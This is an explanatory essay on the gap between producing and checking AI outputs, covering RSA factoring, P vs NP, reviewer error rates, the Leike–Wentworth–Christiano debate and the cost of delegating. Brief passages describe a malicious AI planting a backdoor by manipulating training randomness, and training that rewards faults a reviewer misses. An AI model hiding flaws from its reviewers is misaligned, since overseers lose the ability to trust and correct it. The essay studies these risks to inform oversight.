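# The Generation–Verification Gap and the Limits of Checking AI Outputs

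## What it means to check an AI output

Users of AI systems are often told to check the output. This advice assumes that checking a piece of work is easier than doing it, because a user who has to redo the whole job before trusting the answer has gained nothing by asking. Generation means producing an output, such as an essay, a program or a number, and verification means finding out whether that output is right. Researchers call the amount by which verification is easier or more reliable than generation the generation–verification gap. The gap can be zero, or even negative when a proper check takes more work than producing the output did.

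Factoring large numbers is the usual example of a wide gap. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found the two prime numbers whose product is RSA-896, with the help of the company's model Claude. RSA-896 has 270 decimal digits (896 bits) and comes from a list of challenges that the firm RSA Laboratories started in 1991. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) counts this as the second factoring record in 16 days. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), as *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) recounts, and the search took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 30 years. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, lists the run as taking ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs.

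Checking the result takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each, and a laptop can multiply them and compare the product with the challenge number in far less than a second. Doing this by hand would take roughly 18,000 single-digit multiplications, or a few days of work. A quicker, partial check uses only the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. This check would catch most wrong answers, but plenty of wrong pairs would still pass, so only the full product can confirm the answer. Whoever does the multiplication doesn't need to understand how the software works or trust Weis or Claude.

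The gap also widens as the numbers grow. RSA-2048, a challenge number of the size used in much real encryption, has 2,048 binary digits. Multiplying its factors by the schoolbook method would take about five times as many steps as for RSA-896, but finding them would take about 35 billion times as much work, according to the extrapolation on *Is RSA broken?*.

Computer scientists study this difference in growth. They call a method fast, roughly, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Schoolbook multiplication is fast in this sense because doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every problem with a fast way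 to check a solution also has a fast way to find one.

Nobody has settled whether P = NP, but most specialists expect the answer to be no. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in that answer at 96% on November 24. He had raised it from 95% after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof the day before of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. His confidence had earlier fallen from 97%, after the same two companies refuted a stronger conjecture about how slow the search for solutions has to be.

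Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That claim is too strong, at least for factoring, because no one has proved that a fast factoring method is impossible. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle this, since factoring could still be one of the easy problems in NP. The theory also covers only problems with an exact test of success that a machine can run. A market analysis has no such test, and people disagree about whether work of that kind is easier to check than to produce.

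### Cheaper, or more reliable

The factoring example is about computational effort, as are most of the examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's website. The post adds that some optimisation methods produce a certificate along with the answer. A certificate is extra material that makes an output quick to check. With a certificate, a phone may be able to confirm that a solution is the best possible, even if finding it took a powerful computer.

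Checking an answer can be more reliable than producing one, not just faster. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognize it on a list. Davidson and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models. Because a yes-or-no question leaves fewer ways to go wrong, a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly more often than "What is the capital of France?"

A check that takes little effort may also be less reliable. Skimming an AI's summary of a long contract takes five minutes, where writing the summary would have taken an afternoon, but the skim may miss a misstated deadline that a careful writer with the contract open would have got right. An auditor who rebuilds a company's accounts by a second method spends at least as much effort as the bookkeeper did, but the result deserves more trust than the books alone. Saying that checking is "easier" is therefore incomplete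 without stating how good the check has to be. A user deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to consider the effort required for a check good enough to act on, which may be much more than a five-minute skim.

### When the producer knows more than the checker

Much of the research on the gap concerns whether a single agent, human or model, can judge what it could not have produced. Davidson and colleagues sort these cases by what the agent is judging. Their factual kind is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, and their computational kind is the difference between checking a solution and finding one, as in P versus NP. In the aesthetic kind, someone can see that a passage of Shakespeare is brilliant without being able to write one.

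When a person checks an AI output, the system produces the work and the user verifies it, and the system may draw on a great deal of information that the user doesn't have. The relevant comparison is then between the user's ability to check the output and the difficulty of getting the work done another way, and what the model could verify about its own output is a separate question.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* uses a party to illustrate how a suggested answer changes the task. A shy guest wonders whether he knows anyone there. The host suggests Rose, in the corner by the desserts, and the guest confirms with a glance that he knows her. Without the suggestion, he would have had to search the whole room. A glance is enough because he already knows Rose. If the host had said that the woman in the corner was an excellent cardiologist, the guest could not have confirmed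 it by looking at her.

A user can sometimes check an answer without knowing how to find it. Suppose an AI system offers y = e²ˣ as a solution of the differential equation y′ = 2y. A user who has forgotten every method for solving such equations can still differentiate the answer, get 2e²ˣ, and see that it equals 2y. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that putting a solution back into its equation justifies it even for a student who cannot justify the technique that produced it. The check requires some knowledge, but much less than finding the solution does. It shows that e²ˣ is a solution, but not that there are no solutions of a different form.

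In other cases the checker needs nearly as much expertise as the producer. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Its running time was one that researchers had failed to reach for decades. By their own account, which Aaronson quotes, the main ideas came from an OpenAI model. They then verified the argument carefully before simplifying it, which they could do because they work in the field. For a user without that training, checking the same argument would be no easier than producing it.

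### Where the check sits

In a 2023 paper on interactive alignment, Michael Terry and colleagues described work with an AI system as a cycle in which the user specifies what they want, the system produces an output, and the user evaluates it. Checking in the everyday sense is the last step, but it depends heavily on the first, because much of what the user checks the output against comes from the specification.

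Specifications are rarely complete. A clinic's manager might ask for a program that reminds patients of their appointments a day ahead, and get one that sends some of the messages at three in the morning. Whether the program is faulty depends on whether the manager checks it against the wording of the request, which it satisfies, or against what the clinic obviously wanted. Many users discover what they should have asked for only when they see the output, so they tend to go through several rounds of requesting and checking.

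Software teams formalised this cycle long before AI systems wrote code, and most of the research on checking uses their vocabulary. A pull request is a set of code changes that someone submits for approval before it joins the main program. In code review, someone other than the author reads a pull request and decides whether to approve it. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that run a program and compare its behaviour with what the team expects. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little supervision. When a coding agent writes the pull request, the person who specified the task may also be the only person who reviews the result.

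### What a check needs

Every check compares an output with a criterion, the standard that the output has to meet. For RSA-896, the complete criterion is that the two numbers, both larger than 1, must multiply to the challenge number. Even a simple criterion can be incomplete. *The P vs NP problem*, a post on Anthony Bonato's blog, uses the example of Sudoku, where a filled grid can be checked by scanning it to see whether each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. That criterion is enough to show that a grid is valid. If an AI system is solving a particular puzzle, however, the user must also compare the grid with the digits printed at the start, because a system that changed one of them could return a valid grid that solves a different puzzle.

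The checker also needs access to the relevant facts. A Sudoku grid and its clues contain everything needed to check the answer, but most outputs have to be checked against outside information. If an AI-written report says that a drug trial enrolled 412 patients, the criterion is clear, but rereading the report won't show whether the number is right. The user has to find the trial's own publication, which takes work that isn't apparent from the report.

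Checking also requires attention. A person multiplying two 135-digit numbers by hand will probably forget a carry somewhere, and a tired reviewer can still miss an error with the specification and source documents open. When the criterion is exact enough for a computer to apply, as in factoring, a program can do the check without tiring, but other checks depend on how closely a person looks.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

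A checker can fail by accepting a faulty output or by rejecting a correct one, and a single score doesn't distinguish these errors. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the checker detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a reviewer checks 100 AI outputs and 10 are faulty, the catch rate is measured on those 10 and the false alarm rate on the other 90.

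| | Faulty outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Reviewer accepts | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The catch rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The reviewer gave the right verdict on 88 outputs, but a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have been right on 90. Davidson and colleagues account for this in their measure of verification by subtracting the score a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict. By that measure, the reviewer in the table scores 0.88 − 0.90, or −0.02.

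That verdict is too harsh for most practical purposes, because the formula treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. The review reduced the share of faulty outputs from 10% to under 4% (3 of the 84 accepted), but the reviewer also rejected nine good outputs. That tradeoff is well worth making for a hospital's dosage instructions, though probably not for a batch of birthday invitations.

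The same reviewer's rejections are less reliable when faults are rare. If both rates stay the same but 10 outputs in 1,000 are faulty instead of 10 in 100, the reviewer still catches 7 faults but now also rejects 99 correct outputs, so about fourteen of every fifteen rejections are mistaken. Making an AI system more accurate can therefore make its checker's rejections less likely to be correct, even if the checker is no worse.

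A checker's catch rate also depends on the kind of errors it is checking for. As Davidson and colleagues note, it is much easier to reject "The capital of France is Banana" than "The capital of France is London". A reviewer who catches nine in ten obvious errors may catch few plausible ones, so a catch rate measured on obvious errors is a poor predictor of the rate on plausible ones.

Some researchers count individual faults instead of faulty outputs, which can change the catch rate a great deal. A reviewer who finds one of the five bugs in a pull request and sends it back has caught the only faulty output, so the catch rate is 100% by outputs but 20% by faults. The author may well fix that bug and resubmit the code with the other four.

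## When checking is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields of work. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, wanted AI systems to do much of the research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. If judging research takes less effort than doing it, people can delegate the research to AI systems and spend their time evaluating the results.

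Leike's mathematical evidence was the widespread belief that P ≠ NP. The rest came from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, although few could play in it. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge their employees in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and Leike reasoned that if these judgments didn't work at all, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

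Judging is easy in these examples for different reasons. A football match has a scoreboard, because people who devise sports choose rules that spectators can follow. A phone buyer can hold the phone and watch the battery run down. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. A buyer would need laboratory equipment to find out. A company that rates an employee is judging a year of work, so it can get the rating about right and still miss many individual mistakes. A user about to act on a single AI output can't average over many outputs in this way.

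Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that compared the decisions of separate reviewing committees. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²). The committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the top-rated papers, so reviewers do seem to recognise very strong work. But two committees can also agree because they overlooked the same flaw.

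He allowed for exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than finding out whether encrypted data contains one. In both cases the producer has something the checker lacks. Anyone with the encryption key, for example, could decrypt the data and check whether it contains a dog.

### A program that stops

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objected that the appeal to P and NP is close to circular because NP contains only problems with solutions that are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, some of these problems are hard to solve, but that would not show anything about problems with solutions that are hard to check.

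John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an example where producing is easier than checking. A program halts if it eventually stops. A beginner can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but deciding whether somebody else's program halts can be far harder. For example, a program could work through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds a proof of a contradiction. It would halt only if those axioms were inconsistent. Mathematicians are confident that it would run forever, but watching it run can't confirm this.

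Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were a checker that always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about D, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

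Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge recounts in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. No general procedure can decide even whether a program correctly adds two numbers.

Both results are about a single procedure that has to work for every possible program. A particular program may be very easy to check. For example, one that has no loops and never calls itself must halt. *Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, adds that running a program for five steps shows whether it halts within five steps. Wentworth's comparison is therefore uneven, because the writer needs only one halting program and can choose the easiest, while the checker must handle any program.

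A reader commenting on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) pointed out that people who write code can stay with techniques they understand, whereas people who check it have to deal with whatever the author chose to do. AI users are often in the checker's position.

### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that a user doesn't have to judge every program, because a check good enough for delegation only has to recognise some of the good solutions. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, confirming the height would take very precise instruments, but they can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a user who wanted a program that halts and received the one that searches for contradictions in arithmetic can ask for another.

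This is a strong reply to the halting example, though following it means rejecting some correct outputs. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code which works only if a certain large number is prime. The system may be right that the number is prime but have no evidence for it. He accepts that the user would then have to throw the code away and perhaps run something much slower. In the terms of the previous section, the user tolerates a high false alarm rate to keep the catch rate high.

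Sometimes there is no clearer version to ask for. Leike also describes a system that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions to people. If it designs a drug, people can run trials, but a trial may end before slow side effects appear. A trial of another drug from the same system could miss them too.

The user also has to notice that something is unclear. A commenter on Wentworth's later post distinguished hard-to-check outputs that leave the reviewer unsure from those that leave the reviewer confident but wrong. Reviewers send back only the outputs they know they don't understand. The commenter thought a good reviewer would seldom be confidently wrong, but gave no figures.

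Christiano also argued that it may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security problem, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the same reason for using one AI system to review another's code. If a report names the input that triggers a bug and the line where the code goes wrong, a programmer can check both. Christiano had read some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour inside innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. If the explanation of a vulnerability fails to convince anyone, whoever found it can prove it by breaking into the system.

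### After the last reported flaw

Another commenter under Wentworth's post objected that a user can fix one problem after another as an AI system reports them, without ever learning that the code does what it should. Repairs can also interfere with each other. For example, it is easy to eliminate a medical test's false positives by making it always come back negative, or its false negatives by making it always come back positive, but much harder to eliminate both at once.

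The commenter is right that confirming one flaw doesn't show that none remain. The loop can still provide evidence, and how much depends on the share of flaws the reviewer catches. Suppose half the programs of some kind have a serious flaw, and a reviewer detects 80% of the flawed ones. If the reviewer reports nothing, the chance that a program is flawed drops from 50% to about 17% (0.10 out of 0.60). With a reviewer who detects only 20%, it drops to about 44%. These figures assume that the user can dismiss false reports, which is reasonable if reports are easy to confirm. Asking the same reviewer to look again may add little, because someone who missed a flaw once will tend to miss it again.

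Wentworth doubted that anyone could know how often very well-hidden flaws are caught. People would miss most of these flaws even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that flaws vary in how hard they are to spot. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to find, and ask whether people can construct such flaws on purpose.

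Leike's talk describes an experiment in which researchers take a real AI answer, insert a subtle flaw into some copies, and give each evaluator either the original or a flawed version without saying which. Because the researchers know where the flaws are, they can measure how many the evaluators find. An audience member asked whether inserted flaws were easier to spot than natural ones, and Leike agreed that people tend to insert flaws that aren't very difficult to find. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate for natural flaws.

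### One case or every case

A single example can show that something exists, so a tester needs only one input that makes a program fail to show that it has a bug. But "this program has no bug" is a universal claim, meaning that it covers every case, and no number of successful tests can rule out a failure in an untested case.

A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10²² years to test them all. *Design implement and verify*, an essay on whether anyone can verify that an AI system is safe, points out that a sufficiently complicated adding program may work on the inputs someone tests and fail on others.

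Reasoning can verify a universal claim by covering all the cases at once. Nobody can multiply every pair of odd numbers to check that the product is always odd, but (2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is odd for any integers a and b. Similarly, a programmer who reads the line "return a + b" can see that it adds, though a careful one would also ask what happens when the sum is too large for the computer to store. Checking becomes hard when a claim covers too many cases to try and the code is too tangled to reason about.

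Complexity theory also separates the two kinds of claim. Every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short certificate, as does every "no" answer to a co-NP problem. If a Sudoku-style puzzle on a very large grid has a solution, the filled grid is a certificate. Most specialists expect that some puzzles with no solution have no short certificate showing this. A commenter under Wentworth's post applied the distinction to AI-written plans. Someone who found a hidden message in a plan could show it to everyone, but if there is no hidden message, showing people the plan doesn't establish that.

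Ordinary requests usually mix the kinds. A user who asks for a sorting program wants one program, but it has to sort every list. An accurate summary must contain no false statements, which is also a universal claim, but a user can check every sentence of a twelve-sentence summary.

### What the producer hands over

One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* thought that semiprimes made a better example than halting programs. A semiprime is the product of exactly two primes. For example, someone can produce 8,633 by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A checker who receives only 8,633 can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching 89, the 24th prime. If the checker also receives the factors, the check takes one multiplication, plus a few short divisions to confirm that 89 and 97 are prime.

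With large numbers the difference becomes enormous. To make a semiprime as long as RSA-896, the producer picks random odd numbers of 135 digits and tests each one until two are prime. About one in 155 odd numbers of that length is prime, so this takes around 310 quick tests and then a multiplication. A checker given only the product can quickly show that it isn't prime. But nobody knows a fast way to tell whether it has exactly two prime factors without finding them, which takes a search like the one for RSA-896. If the producer includes the factors, the checker can skip the search.

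Confirming that each factor is prime means checking a universal claim, that no smaller number except 1 divides it. A 135-digit number has too many possible divisors to try them all, but number theorists have found a shortcut, the statistical primality test. In a common version, a number that isn't prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes forty rounds less than once in 10²⁴. Critics of Leike's approach had used this case to argue that it is easy to claim that a number is prime, while an opponent who wants to refute the claim has to find a divisor. Leike answered that people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as sufficient evidence.

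So the size of the gap depends on what the producer gives the checker. Someone who makes a semiprime can supply its factors with no extra work, because they started from them. Similarly, a program's author usually knows why it halts. For example, a counter may go down by one on each pass through a loop that ends at zero. A user who gets this explanation can check it against the code.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, put a general form of this argument to Wentworth. For a fixed yes-or-no problem, if the checker may accept any valid kind of proof, checking never has to be harder than producing, because the checker can always ignore what the producer sent and run the producer's own method. This is less useful to an AI user than to a mathematician, since the producer's method is the AI model, and running the same model again may repeat the same mistake.

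Certificates can also leave the hardest part of a check undone. A computer can confirm a formal proof that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write the specification. Wentworth says that stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. He gives a more extreme example, a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He couldn't verify it because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A page reference beside each sentence of an AI-written summary is a useful certificate that spares the reader a search, but it doesn't help the reader find what the summary left out.

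Another option is to limit what the producer may submit. Checking whether HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless can be difficult, so many websites don't accept it from users and instead offer a simpler formatting language in which harmful instructions are much harder to write.

### Producers who work against the check

A hostile author can put a flaw where a reviewer is least likely to look, while an honest author doesn't choose where mistakes occur. Christiano thought that this accounts for almost all of the difficulty in checking things like secure software, since an attacker can work on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. Leike gives the example of a malicious system that could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model, by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read the training code carefully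 and approve it.

Programmers normally find out whether code works by running it, but code that may contain an attack isn't safe to run until someone has reviewed it. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

Reviewers can meet the same problem without any hostile author. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of an AI system's faulty drafts, and the developer trains the system on the reviewer's verdicts. The training discourages the faults the reviewer notices, but it rewards drafts with faults the reviewer misses as much as it rewards good ones. The system may well make fewer faults overall, but a growing share of those that remain will be ones this reviewer misses. The reviewer will then catch less than 90% of the faulty drafts, even when working as carefully as before.

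This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum thread about an earlier essay by Leike, considered it the main obstacle to delegating alignment research and concluded that evaluation is then no easier than generation. That conclusion is too strong for outputs with an exact and complete test. No amount of training will produce two wrong numbers whose product is RSA-896. The conclusion is much more plausible for research proposals, where the only test is whether a reviewer finds them convincing.

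### What people choose to delegate

Christiano suspected that most people's belief in the gap comes from experience and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth replied that such examples are a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work they can check and so have the most experience with that kind of delegation. This matters for AI because users can now ask a system for almost anything, including work that people would have avoided giving to a contractor because they couldn't judge the result.

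Wentworth added that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If overlooking an error in a paper carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. This is convincing for fraud, since a meaningful chance of prison deters many people. It is less convincing for a single AI output that somebody is about to act on, because an error that gets past the check does the same damage however likely the check was to catch it. But some users don't need every output to be right. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions consulting projects that estimate whether a language model's error rate is acceptable for the job.

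In his 2024 post, Wentworth extended the argument to shopping. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't see. A commenter reported the opposite experience, that a closer look at popular products mostly turns up clever features the buyer hadn't appreciated. Both relied on impressions. Even if Wentworth is right, he would still find it easier to compare several refrigerators than to build a better one. His examples show that checking can be hard, but it can still be easier than producing. Users need to know whether checking is easier than producing to decide whether to delegate, and how hard checking is to decide how far to trust the result.

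### Conditions for an easy check

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists what makes a task easy to verify. Jason Wei is an AI researcher, and his interest is in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He names five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
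- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions come in degrees, so that it is possible to rank them.

His example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping and measure the outer one, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

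Only some of this applies to a person checking one output. Ranking matters in training because a system improves by learning which of two poor attempts was less bad, but a user often needs only a yes or a no. Running many checks at once matters to a company with thousands of outputs, but hardly at all to someone with a single letter to send. Everyone needs agreement about what counts as good and a check that tracks it. *LLM verification* (2025) separates outputs whose quality is a matter of human judgment, such as jokes, from outputs whose truth depends on the outside world. A person can check a joke by reading it, but has to look beyond the output to check a claim about the world.

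The importance of low noise is easy to underestimate. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is bad. If the product fails, a worker who built one connector still doesn't know whether that connector was good, so even the final outcome is a poor check on an individual contribution.

Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, though it took engineers years to build. This is true of what the layperson can see, such as whether photos load, but not of whether the site keeps passwords safe or can handle a sudden rush of visitors. He also gives examples where the gap is zero or negative. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, because the checker has to go through every column. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out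 whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people takes years, though proposing it takes only a moment.

In both the essay and the diet examples, the producer skipped the work that would have made the output reliable, though Wei doesn't mention this. An author who looked up every fact while writing would have spent about as long on the facts as the fact-checker does, and a team that had really established the diet's benefits would also have needed years. Checking can easily take longer than producing when the producer only guesses. AI systems are very good at producing text that reads as if somebody had done the work, so a user can't tell from the text alone whether it was researched or guessed.

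Wei adds that preparation can widen the gap. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with a thorough set of tests, a programming site can judge any submitted solution in moments. The preparation saves work if it can be reused to check many outputs, but a user with a single problem and no answer key has to solve the problem to make one.

The table applies these conditions to five outputs a user might request from an AI system. The last column compares a check good enough to act on with doing the work properly.

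| Output | Is the criterion clear? | What the check has to cover | What the producer can supply | Is checking easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Yes, exact | Every column of digits | Nothing that saves much work | No, about the same by hand |
| Summary of a long contract | Partly; what counts as important is a judgment | Each statement, and the whole contract for omissions | A page reference for each statement | Yes for the statements, much less so for omissions |
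| Code change | Partly; tests are exact, but the user's intentions may be unwritten | Every situation the program may meet | A small, plainly written change with tests | Yes where good tests already exist, otherwise often not |
| Security guarantee | Only after someone has defined which attacks count | Every possible attack, including one the author planted | A formal proof, or a design that rules out whole types of attack | Often not, although a single reported flaw is easy to confirm |
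| Empirical finding | Yes in principle, but the answer lies in the world | The analysis, the data and how the researchers collected them | Raw data and the code for the analysis | Yes for errors in the analysis; no if the check means repeating the study |

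## What a check costs and how much effort people give it

A user who delegates a task to an AI system has to explain the task, review the output and sometimes do the work anyway. The expected cost, in minutes, is

g + v + [(1 − p)s + pf]h + (1 − p)(1 − s)L

where

- g is the time it takes to instruct the system,
- v is the time it takes to review the output,
- h is the time the user would need to do the task alone,
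- p is the chance that the output is right,
- s is the reviewer's catch rate,
- f is the reviewer's false alarm rate, and
- L is the cost of a missed error, converted into minutes.

The user spends g and v every time. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the user rejects the output, either because they notice it is wrong or because they mistake a right output for a wrong one. In this formula, a user who rejects the output then does the task themselves. The last term accounts for wrong outputs that the user accepts. Delegating is worthwhile, on average, if the total is less than h.

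Suppose a task takes 400 minutes by hand, 10 minutes to explain and 100 minutes to review. The AI system is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty outputs and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The chance of a rejection is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%, so redoing rejected work by hand adds 42 minutes on average. A faulty output gets through 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). Delegating the task takes an average of 152 minutes plus 0.04L, where L is the time lost to a missed error. This is less than 400 minutes as long as L is below about 6,200 minutes, or roughly 13 eight-hour days.

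The reviewer accepts 89.5% of all outputs, including faulty ones that make up 4% of all outputs. A review of an hour and forty minutes has therefore cut the error rate from 10% of all outputs to about 4.5% of accepted ones.

Skipping the review would cost 10 minutes plus 0.1L. The table compares the three options, in minutes, for different values of L.

| Cost of an error (L) | Accept unchecked | Delegate and review | Do it by hand |
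|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 192 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 410 | 312 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 552 | 400 |

Reviewing is the option that takes the least time overall only when an error wastes between about 2,370 and 6,200 minutes. Below that range, the review takes more time than it saves, so not checking a low-stakes output may be sensible.

The comparison assumes that the user makes no mistakes when working alone. If more than about 4.5% of their own work is wrong, delegating with a review takes less time overall, no matter how much time an error wastes. The formula also treats review time and catch rate as independent, though a shorter review usually catches less. If cutting the review to 20 minutes lowered the catch rate from 60% to 20%, the shorter review would be better only for errors that waste less than 2,400 minutes each.

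Users rarely know these numbers. They can count the outputs they reject, but they may never discover the errors they miss, so both p and s are hard to estimate from experience.

### Review times for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) measured how long professional work takes to do and to check. OpenAI collected the tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals reported that the work took 404 minutes on average, while expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI system's version. Review therefore took about 27% as long as doing the work, a much smaller gap than in factoring.

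Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need to try a model once, review the result, and redo the task if the result wasn't good enough. Their calculation is the formula above with a perfect reviewer (s = 1 and f = 0), no penalty for missed errors, and the model's running time in place of g. They set p to the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a professional's.

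GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, won on 39% of tasks. It finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but reviewing its work and redoing rejected tasks brought the expected time to about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as the professionals alone. GPT-4o, an older model, won on 12.5% of tasks and made the work slower, with an expected time of about 464 minutes. Asking GPT-5 again after each rejection until an output was accepted would take about 291 minutes.

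A better model reduces the time spent redoing outputs but not the time spent reviewing them. If every output were good enough to use, the total time would still be about 114 minutes, nearly all of it review, and the professional would work about 3.6 times as fast. As the model becomes more reliable, a user could save a larger share of the remaining time by not checking.

These estimates are too harsh in counting every output that didn't beat the professional's as a failure. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they most often rated the work acceptable but subpar, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a user redid only that share of the failures, the expected time would drop to about 185 minutes.

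In other respects the estimates are generous. They assume a perfect reviewer, but graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The graders also ranked the model's work against another version of the same task, which an ordinary user doesn't have. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves these out. Trying GPT-5 once saves an estimated 44 minutes per task. If one task in a hundred had a missed mistake that led to 4,400 minutes of lost time, or about nine working days, that saving would disappear.

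Users can reduce the work of checking by reviewing only some outputs, but the share they need to review depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

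*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that an AI system's explanation of its answer improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Fok and Weld compared 29 tests in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and an explanation. In five of the tests, the explanation let people verify the advice, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either did alone.

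In 21 of the other 24, the person and the system together did not beat both the person alone and the system alone. The remaining three were ambiguous, because people also succeeded when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had come out, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks.

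Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which parts of the input had influenced the system. For example, a system that detects fake product reviews might highlight the words that most affected its verdict. The highlights show how the system reached its answer, but a reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. By contrast, if a system answers a factual question and quotes the relevant sentence from a trusted source, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence.

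Fok and Weld compare the useful kind of explanation to a certificate, such as a highlighted path through a maze. If the path runs through a wall, that route fails, though another may work.

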